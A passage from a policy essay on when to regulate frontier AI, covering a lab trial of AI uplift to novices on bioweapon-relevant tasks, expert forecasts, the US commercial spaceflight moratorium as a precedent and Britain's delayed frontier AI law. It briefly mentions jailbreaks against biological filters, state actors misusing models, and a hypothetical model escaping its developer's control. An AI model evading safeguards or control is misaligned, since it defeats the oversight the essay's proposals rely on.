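Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed it (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to AI more than doubling them.

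Other measures pointed to some benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the internet group. This gap fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance overall, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a model chosen after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

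This result does not establish that mid-2025 models were safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, the AI group's success rate of 5.2 percent has a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 13 percent. That range includes the 10 percent chance of success that Karnofsky, in his account of if-then commitments, suggested might count as substantial.

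The comparison with Karnofsky's line is loose, because he meant the chance of producing and releasing a real weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate pieces, which made it easier than a real project. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and eight weeks to do the work, while Karnofsky's imagined attacker had six months. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

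This is almost certainly the trial that Anthropic described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company wrote that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Hong and colleagues name the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders and thank Anthropic staff. However, two weeks after the trial's last session, Anthropic described the study as still to come. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

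Experts disagree about how much protection a lack of hands-on skill gives. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on this protection may create a false sense of security. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) write that relying on it is a weak security strategy. The trial's results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the researchers had expected novices to find hard without a mentor, but very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence.

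### How late the answer came

Hong and colleagues started the trial on 26 June 2025 with models that included Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Their paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then the developers had replaced the models tested. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the paper's references include documents for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

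In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers counted four frontier model launches while the sessions were still running. He writes that companies typically plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so an eight-week trial can't fit before release even if the analysis is instant.

A late result would matter little if newer models were no more helpful to novices. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which reports a review they did with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions worse. Some failures that looked like clumsy laboratory work had therefore begun with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues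 expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. They base this prediction on the models' advice rather than on a new test of what people can do with it, so it doesn't show that 2026 models are dangerous. But it makes the trial's headline number much less reassuring in 2026. The review also appeared more than 16 months after the trial's first session.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

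If tests are slow, governments might ask experts to predict when the danger will come. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

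Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. Their forecast was off by at least five years for a capability that the experts associated with a fivefold rise in risk.

The forecasters then erred in the opposite direction on the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts and the rates the trial's researchers had assumed when planning it.

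| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate. So experts greatly overestimated both how long models would take to pass the tests and how useful they would be to a novice.

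People who favour waiting can fairly point out that the better evidence lowered the estimates of risk. When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again reduced their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A law that treated the virology test as proof of danger would have been triggered in April 2025, and many of these forecasters would have called it a false alarm.

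The first panel predicted that the risk would rise to 1.5 percent once models matched the virologists. The second panel, which answered after models had done so, still put it at 0.3 percent before hearing any trial results. The comparison is rough, because the panels contained different people and the two surveys defined the outbreak slightly differently. Still, the threshold seems to have stopped alarming experts by the time models crossed it. A legislature that waits for experts to be alarmed before it regulates could find that their alarm fades each time models pass a test.

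The forecasters expected that if the trial were repeated, 7 percent of an AI-assisted group would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. They also said that success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without it would raise their median estimate of outbreak risk to 0.7 percent. The dates deserve little confidence because the earlier panel badly misjudged the pace of progress.

### Safeguards adopted without proof

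Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, nine months before the paper on the trial came out. By February 2026 it had extended them to every model of similar or greater general capability, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both newer Opus models. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, an assistant that carries out tasks on the web, with the safeguards it reserves for high biological capability. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of such capability.

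These decisions support a strong reply to the objection that thresholds are hard to detect in time. If a promise or a law requires safeguards whenever a developer can't rule danger out, nobody has to be certain of the danger, and the developer needs only tests that are good at ruling it out. A late laboratory trial then does little harm, because the safeguards are already in place and the results are used to confirm or relax them.

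Money can also buy better tests. According to METR's post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The post proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether the quick benchmarks are still reliable, and suggests a continuous trial for periods when constant evidence is needed. It also urges companies to build safeguards before any trial shows they are needed, because the filters take months to develop.

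The reply is right about the cost of testing. Because so few novices succeed, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, using the standard formula and the same one-sided test. That is a little over three times the size of the 2025 trial. It would cost about $6 million if costs rose in proportion, but probably less, since most costs are fixed, according to METR's post. By comparison, SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

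Time and staff are harder to obtain. Setting up the first trial took four people more than a year, though the next should go faster. Suppose a new eight-week trial started every six months and the researchers reported results six weeks after it ended, much sooner than they did in 2025. If a model were released the day after a trial began, the next trial would start 26 weeks later and its results would come 14 weeks after that, or 40 weeks in all. A continuous trial could cut the wait to about 14 weeks. METR's post accepts the delay only where a company can reverse a release, for example by tightening the filters on a model that runs on its own computers. A company cannot reverse a release once the model's weights are public.

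The trial also tested only one kind of attacker. A trained team or a state programme would start with much more skill, and according to the METR post, trials with experts would probably be substantially harder to run. Some evidence about such users has come from monitoring instead. In September 2026 The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported on the company's account of how people had misused its models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed that account before publication, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Such attempts don't show that the model made a difference, and a company sees them only after releasing the model.

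Precaution has worked better than testing. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it knew of no publicly available jailbreak that defeated its biological filters across the board, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones its paid testers found in private. But a precaution protects only the systems to which a company applies it. Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, yet according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, and outside vendors had done some vetting, so it may have done no harm.

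The forecasts that make safeguards look most effective assume binding rules as well as voluntary action. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 percent with safeguards. The safeguards included a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, and a requirement that frontier models stay proprietary. Some of the reduction therefore comes from rules that the strictest form of the premature-regulation argument would postpone.

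A precautionary trigger takes effect on doubt alone, before danger has been demonstrated, as happened in biology in May 2025. People who want to wait before regulating, but accept such a trigger for a company's promise, have to explain why it shouldn't also trigger a law. Insisting on demonstrated danger avoids that problem, but it means relying on trials like Active Site's, which took eight months to report on models that had been superseded and could not rule out a doubling of a novice's chances. In the earlier calculation, the chance of detecting danger in time is therefore high if doubt is enough and low if the law requires proof.

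The filters were affordable, but a duty to pause development would be far more expensive if triggered by mistake. The case for acting before a danger is confirmed is therefore strong for safeguards of modest cost and weaker for a pause. Dean Ball wanted the potential for catastrophe "more clearly demonstrated", and he could say that a company's inability to rule out a danger demonstrates nothing. He thought policymakers would respond within 6 to 18 months, so if that inability does count as a demonstration, the 18 months ended in November 2026.

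## Waiting periods written into law: spaceflight and the AI moratorium

Dean Ball asked lawmakers to hold off, but his approach left them free to change their minds at any time. Other advocates of delay want a law that forbids new AI rules for a fixed time, and they cite American spaceflight as a precedent. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses private rocket launches, from making most rules on passenger safety for eight years, so that the industry could develop first. This "learning period" has now lasted almost 22 years and runs until January 2028.

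### What Congress barred

The *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004* let the FAA regulate the design and operation of spacecraft to protect the people on board. For eight years, however, the agency could restrict only design features and operating practices that had killed or seriously injured someone on a licensed or permitted commercial flight, or had contributed to an unplanned event that posed a high risk of death or serious injury. The FAA had to describe the incident behind each rule. After the eight years, it could propose rules without pointing to an incident, as long as it considered the industry's evolving safety standards.

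The spaceflight waiting period comes close to putting the premature-regulation argument into law. It allows a rule only after an accident or a near miss in flight, not after a failure on a test stand or a worrying engineering analysis.

Instead of following passenger safety rules, a company must tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers must then consent in writing. The company must give crew members the same warning about certification.

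The bar never covered danger to anyone else. Congress stated that it did not limit the FAA's power to protect public health and safety or property, and companies have needed a licence or permit for every launch with people on board. The FAA also uses this power to set qualifications for crew, because it treats them as part of the system that keeps a rocket from harming the public.

### Eight extensions

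The eight-year period was originally due to end on 23 December 2012. The amendment notes to *License applications and requirements*, the section of the U.S. Code that now contains the rule, list eight later end dates.

| Extension became law | New end date | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2012 | 1 October 2015 | 2 years 9 months |
| 30 September 2015 | 1 April 2016 | 6 months |
| 25 November 2015 | 1 October 2023 | 7 years 6 months |
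| 30 September 2023 | 1 January 2024 | 3 months |
| 26 December 2023 | 9 March 2024 | 2 months |
| 8 March 2024 | 11 May 2024 | 2 months |
| 16 May 2024 | 1 January 2025 | nearly 8 months |
| 23 December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | 3 years |

Three long extensions account for more than 13 of the 15 added years. The 2015 space law added the most time. Every other extension was one provision in a broader law, most recently the annual defence authorisation act. Going by these dates, the bar appears to have lapsed for five days in May 2024.

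The FAA may not propose rules until the bar ends in January 2028, so they will take effect some time after that. In 2023 the agency expected to need about five years to reach a final rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). That included 18 months for an industry committee to give advice and about three and a half years for everything else. If the FAA needs three and a half years from January 2028, the first rules will arrive around mid-2031. It could save time by preparing before the bar ends, since the law lets it discuss possible approaches with companies.

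### Flights and accidents

By May 2025 companies had flown 51 licensed or permitted missions with people on board, with more of them since 2021 than in the previous 17 years. Three American companies (Blue Origin, SpaceX and Virgin Galactic) can now take people to space. No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial mission, but in 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other.

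The crash met the condition for an exception, so the FAA could have made a rule, but it didn't. The federal investigators who examined the crash recommended no new regulation, and Congress extended the learning period twice the following year. The trigger in the 2004 law allows the agency to act but doesn't require it to, whereas the trigger in a conditional law brings duties into force.

The flight record is also too short to judge safety with much confidence. One disaster in 36 suborbital flights is a rate of 2.8 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than 0.1 to about 14 percent. NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to show that their design has at most a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. Demonstrating that from flights alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 800 flights in a row without a loss, or 80 years at ten flights a year. NASA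 therefore relies on engineering estimates, which the FAA cannot use to justify a rule during the learning period.

### Was the industry ready for rules?

The 2015 law included a way to judge when the learning period could end. The FAA had to name metrics that might show when the industry was ready for rules, and an independent organisation had to assess its progress by the end of 2022. In 2017 the FAA published a list of indicators, such as why people were flying, how many companies there were, and whether they had a voluntary system for reporting safety problems. It set no target numbers because it wanted to give Congress "maximum flexibility".

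RAND's independent review, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023), found that many of the metrics were too vague to measure. Companies treated much of the relevant data as proprietary, so the reviewers could not assess their safety practices directly. Interviewees struggled to name a clear threshold for readiness. Most thought some parts of the industry might be ready for some kinds of rules while others were not.

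Ligor and colleagues still recommended letting the period end in October 2023, with more resources for the FAA and with committees to bring industry into the rule-making. They did not say which rules the agency should make or when. They found no sign that the moratorium itself had helped companies develop voluntary standards, which had been one of the hopes for it. Standards bodies had published 20 relevant standards, SpaceNews reported, but nobody could confirm that companies were following them consistently.

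In September 2023 the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready to move to a new safety framework. Congress extended the waiting period on the last day of that month.

The companies disagreed with the FAA. The human spaceflight operators on its industry advisory committee unanimously called the learning period crucial, and the committee thought readiness would come only when flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". In April 2025 a second committee, which the FAA had set up to advise on passenger safety rules, found no "urgent need for a new safety framework", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

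The two sides also disagree about whether standards or rules should come first. Supporters of another extension want companies to agree on standards that can then inform the rules. The FAA suspects that companies have written few standards partly because no rules were coming. If both are right, the industry could stay unready for rules as long as the bar on them lasts.

### Two readings of the learning period

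One reading is that the wait gave a new industry time to develop. *Support H.R. 6131*, a briefing by the Alliance for Space Development, which lobbies for commercial space, says that the first commercial passenger flights took place only in 2021. Congress had expected them soon after 2004, so the original eight years ended before there was much to learn from. The Alliance wants the period to last until at least 2029, which would allow eight years of paying flights. It also argues that the FAA needs no new powers when it has never used the ones it has. Regulators writing a rule in 2012 would have had to guess how passenger spacecraft would work.

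It is unclear how much the bar contributed to the growth. The Alliance blames the late start on engineering difficulties and the 2008 financial crisis, which the bar could not have prevented. SpaceX also had to meet NASA's safety requirements to carry NASA astronauts, so at least one of the three companies succeeded while meeting a demanding outside standard.

The other reading, which fits the years since 2023 better, is that the learning period shows how a temporary wait becomes permanent. By then companies were flying passengers regularly, and both the regulator and the reviewer Congress had requested wanted the period to end. Support for extending it came mainly from the companies that would face the rules. They may well be right that the industry is young, but "young" has no agreed meaning here, and the indicators that could have defined it contained no numbers.

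Setting an end date in advance is one of the obvious safeguards against endless delay, but Congress has set nine for this law, including the original, and replaced eight of them. Members of the last Congress proposed a tenth, in October 2031.

### Thierer's learning period for AI

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed the same device for AI in 2024. He developed it in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), his comments to a working group of the House of Representatives. He preferred broad pre-emption, in which federal law would override state AI laws, but doubted that Congress could agree on what a national framework should contain. A moratorium would let Congress postpone that decision while still stopping states from writing their own rules.

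Thierer wanted a moratorium that would limit certain new federal, state and local AI rules for a set time. He argued that it would give new kinds of AI "breathing space", especially those from small companies and open-source developers, and give officials and experts time to work out which problems deserve regulation. Existing law on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products would still apply. "At a minimum", he wrote, the moratorium should stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models. His main example of such a law was SB 1047.

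The argument about small companies is weak for SB 1047, which covered only very expensive models. The concern about open-source developers who build on such models is more reasonable. Existing law is also a poor substitute for catastrophes, because most of the remedies Thierer lists apply after someone has been hurt.

Thierer gave two precedents, the 2004 spaceflight law and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from singling out online commerce for special taxes. He cited both again when he testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025. Both measures began as temporary. Congress made the tax law permanent in 2016, as Thierer noted, and the spaceflight measure is on its eighth extension.

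### The ten-year ban of 2025

When Thierer testified, a House committee had already approved a moratorium as part of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that, for ten years from enactment, the moratorium would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have covered existing laws as well as new ones.

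States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to use, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. None of the exceptions Frazier and Thierer list depended on an accident or on evidence of danger, so this version was stricter than the spaceflight law. It was looser in one respect, because Congress and federal agencies would have remained free to regulate AI.

The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025. Supporters of the moratorium had put it in a budget bill partly because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 votes. Amodei publicly objected that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze. In 2024, Anthropic had forecast that serious misuse might become possible by August 2027, almost eight years before a ban that began in July 2025 would have ended.

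In the Senate, a compromise that cut the ban to five years failed to win support. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the ban, and 40 state attorneys general had urged Congress to let states protect their citizens from AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first supported the ban but turned against it because she wanted federal protections for children and creators in place before Congress blocked state ones.

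The vote is weak evidence about what senators thought of catastrophic risk, because most of the examples in the debate concerned privacy, voice cloning, hiring and housing. The Senate rejected the ban mainly because it would have left states unable to deal with harms already occurring. Pre-emption came up again in the federal bills of 2026.

### Forbidding rules and not yet making them

A legislature that has only postponed a law can pass it whenever it chooses. Britain has delayed its promised AI law, for example, but no statute requires Parliament to wait. A state under a federal ban must persuade Congress and the president to lift it before it can begin writing its own law.

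Ball's case for waiting relied on governments, including California's, responding quickly to evidence. The 2025 ban would have blocked the governments most likely to do so.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that someone detects a danger in time. Suppose too that the states then have a 50 percent chance of getting a rule into force before the harm, and that Congress, independently, has a 20 percent chance. The overall chance of a timely rule is 54 percent. Without the states it falls to 18 percent. In the earlier illustration, waiting was better than an early rule only if that chance was above about 34 percent, so a ban on state laws could turn a reasonable wait into a bad one. (This assumes that a state rule would work as well as a federal one.)

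A statutory ban has an advantage over voluntary waiting because companies and investors can plan around it. They can't rely on all 50 states choosing to wait, since any one of them might pass a law at any time. A ban also protects them from a legislature that panics over a false alarm, but it would restrain a legislature responding to a real danger in the same way.

A ban can also leave the regulator less prepared. The FAA has had difficulty filling posts in its space office, and both industry committees doubted that it had the resources to take on passenger safety. Some observers cited by the Congressional Research Service worry that a high-profile accident could push Congress and the FAA to make rules in a hurry, and argue that it would be better to write them carefully beforehand.

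### Who bears the risk

The biggest difference between the two cases is who could get hurt. A space tourist chooses to fly and signs a form after receiving a written warning. If the rocket fails, the dead are likely to be the people on board, and the industry can learn from their deaths without endangering millions. Someone killed in a pandemic started with an AI model's help would not have agreed to the risk, and might never have used AI.

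In the 2004 spaceflight law, Congress postponed rules that protect willing passengers but kept the rules that protect everyone else. Rules against AI catastrophe belong with the second group, so the law is a poor precedent for postponing them. It is a better precedent for letting adults try an experimental AI product at their own risk.

Ligor and colleagues think spaceflight companies have a strong commercial motive to avoid accidents, since a crash would scare off customers. AI developers have a weaker motive of this kind, because many of the victims of a catastrophe would not be their customers.

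The accident trigger would also work badly for AI. Waiting for a "serious or fatal injury" before making a rule is tolerable when an accident kills a handful of people, but for catastrophic risks it would mean waiting until a catastrophe had happened. The exception's near-miss trigger is more promising, because lawmakers could define an AI equivalent, such as a model that gets out of its developer's control without doing much damage. They would also need to create a duty to report such events and give someone the authority to investigate them, as federal investigators investigated the SpaceShipTwo crash.

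AI develops much faster than private spaceflight. In two decades of private spaceflight, companies flew 51 missions, so officials who waited a few extra years missed little. AI developers launched four frontier models during the eight-week Active Site laboratory trial. A moratorium modelled more closely on the 2004 spaceflight law would protect AI companies from early rules on risks their customers knowingly accept. Governments could still regulate dangers to everyone else from the first day and require a licence.

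## Britain's promised law on the most powerful models

British governments of both main parties have accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the companies building the most powerful models will eventually need binding rules. In December 2026 Britain still had no law imposing them. Congress had told American spaceflight regulators to wait, but Parliament could have passed a law at any time, so each delay was a choice by ministers. They usually gave a reason, and lack of evidence was only one of several.

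### Sunak's refusal to rush

On 26 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. In the most unlikely but extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of it completely. He said people didn't need to worry about this yet, but leaders had a responsibility to act.

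Sunak chose not to act through legislation. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He wanted a presumption in favour of innovation, and doubted that anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Better knowledge would eventually resolve that doubt, but no discovery about AI could end the presumption.

Sunak set out to get that knowledge. Only the companies were testing their models for safety at the time, and he didn't want them "marking their own homework", so he announced a government AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) to examine each new type of model. Britain therefore began building its capacity before regulating, as Winter and Bullock later recommended.

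### The condition for legislating

The government turned Sunak's position into a policy in February 2024. In DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ministers wrote that AI would require legislation in every country "once understanding of risk has matured". If they acted too soon, they thought, the rules might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. They would consider binding measures only if:

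- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
- they had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- they were not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- they were confident that new duties would cut the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition

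Outsiders could check some of this. Lawyers can compare the risks with existing powers, and DSIT had already partly conceded that those powers fall short when it admitted that general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. Confidence in voluntary measures is the only item on the list where doubt counts in favour of a law, and a single event, such as a developer refusing to let the institute test a model, could undermine it.

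Under the government's other conditions, doubt counts against a law. Ministers would need evidence that existing safeguards are inadequate, and testing might not provide it. DSIT wrote that the institute would not declare any system "safe", because the available techniques might not justify such a verdict. A verdict of "unsafe" based on the same techniques could also be disputed. The effects of a law on risk and innovation can only be forecast before it passes. DSIT also set no date for legislation and no measure of when understanding had "matured". It left that judgement to ministers, who would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

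Ministers could therefore have declared the condition met whenever they liked, but nobody else could have shown that it was. Having five requirements also made the condition harder to meet. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being satisfied, all five would be satisfied only about a third of the time.

DSIT's proposals could have supplied a condition for legislating that outsiders could check. It proposed thresholds based on computing power and capability tests, and expected the institute to act as an early warning system. But the thresholds would determine which developers a law covered, not when Parliament would pass it. After a warning, the institute would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with existing regulators. A promise to introduce a bill within six months of a developer refusing a test, or of a specified finding by the institute, would have limited ministers'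 freedom but let others hold them to account. DSIT promised an update on its plans by the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost power that July.

### Labour's short bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and did not make this conditional on evidence. The party won a large majority, but two weeks later the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of bills included none on AI, and the speech did not explain why.

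The new government still intended to legislate. According to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, ministers agreed with a House of Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation. They said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and would give the institute a statutory basis. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year.

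Ministers planned a short bill that would have made developers hand over their models to the institute for testing. It would not have set a safety standard or stopped any release. Casper and colleagues would call it process regulation. Sunak's argument about understanding had little force against the bill, because the bill would have helped to produce that understanding.

Ministers delayed the bill for other reasons. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that rules would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next session, covering both safety and copyright. AI companies and the creative industries were then disputing whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission.

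A wider bill has a practical justification, since Parliament has limited time and a government may not get a second bill on the same subject. But ministers had now tied a comparatively simple testing duty to one of the hardest arguments in technology policy. The King's Speech that opened the next session in May 2026 included neither the short bill nor the wider one.

In July Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. He also said the institute already received recent frontier models before their release.

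### Towards a law and back again

Andy Burnham became prime minister that month, and for a while ministers sounded more willing to act. In September, a government spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A week later, Narayan's letter to a Commons committee chair (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

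On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". He told Parliament the same day that the government might strengthen its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to cover AI cyber risks and loss of control, possibly through the reporting of near misses.

In a comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) went further, writing that the government had tabled a clause giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If so, ministers could have obtained much of the short bill by another route. But six weeks later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) described the bill as a measure for essential services, data centres and IT suppliers, and did not mention such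 a power.

At the end of November, the institute's directors warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors remained highly uncertain. Current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

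This is close to what DSIT had asked for in 2024, although the directors were describing future models and DSIT's condition concerned safeguards that were already inadequate. A bill introduced that week would probably have taken many months to come into force, so it would have governed future models anyway.

Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wanted independent experts to be able to check that developers were managing the risks. The measures his office listed did not include a bill on frontier models.

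On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a law on the most powerful models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reports that he feared Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and that he said no single country could pass such a law. He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, which was the only provision in the short bill. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

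Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a company might withhold a model from Britain to avoid a costly rule. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Senator Wiener had made much the same point about California. Byrne's answer is strong for a testing duty, because developers already submit models voluntarily, and a company that withdrew would lose British customers to avoid something it already does. His answer is weaker for an expensive rule, or if Washington sided with the companies.

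More evidence of danger would weaken Sunak's argument that nobody understands AI well enough to regulate it. But Reynolds's fear of losing access to the models is likely to grow as they become more dangerous, because Britain would lose more by going without more capable models.

### What voluntary access achieved

The government's best reply is that Britain got much of what the short bill was meant to achieve without passing it. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, and in October Narayan told Parliament that they were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the institute and its American counterpart in 2025 to strengthen their safeguards, and how developers gave deep access to their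 systems.

The institute has also published a Frontier AI Trends Report on what the most advanced models can do. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung calls the Trends Report the most robust public evidence of its kind from a government body. She is the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so she is partly judging her own work. But the institute did work as an early warning system, since the November letter reached the prime minister within days and changed what he said in public.

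Narayan compared the institute to Britain's first factory inspectors, whose posts Parliament created in 1833 because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports his claim that laws need expert institutions. But the inspectors had a statute behind them and a legal right to enter the mills, while the institute has no statute behind it and no legal right of access to AI models.

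A week and a half before the letter, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or that companies will disclose incidents. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee, which Byrne chairs, listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a release.

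Access had begun to look uncertain. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" it. Constantin also cites a report in The Guardian that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. If the officials were right, companies that object to a law can discourage ministers from passing it by threatening to end a voluntary arrangement that exists only because there is no law. It would also mean that ministers lacked confidence in the voluntary measures, which was one of DSIT's conditions for legislating.

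Ministers could reduce this risk by keeping the AI Security Institute separate from enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends against making it a regulator, so that companies continue to trust it. The paper also recommends a narrow bill on frontier safety that leaves technical details such as thresholds to expert authorities.

### How much of the delay the argument explains

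The table groups the reasons that ministers gave or that newspapers reported at the time. Reynolds's reason falls under relations with the United States because British access depends on American companies and, judging by Narayan's negotiations, partly on the American government.

| Date | Decision | Reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Sunak declines to legislate | AI not yet understood; a presumption for innovation | Immature evidence; competitiveness |
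| February 2024 | DSIT sets conditions for a law | Early rules could miss the risks or stifle innovation | Immature evidence; competitiveness |
| July 2024 | No AI bill in the King's Speech | None in the speech | Unstated |
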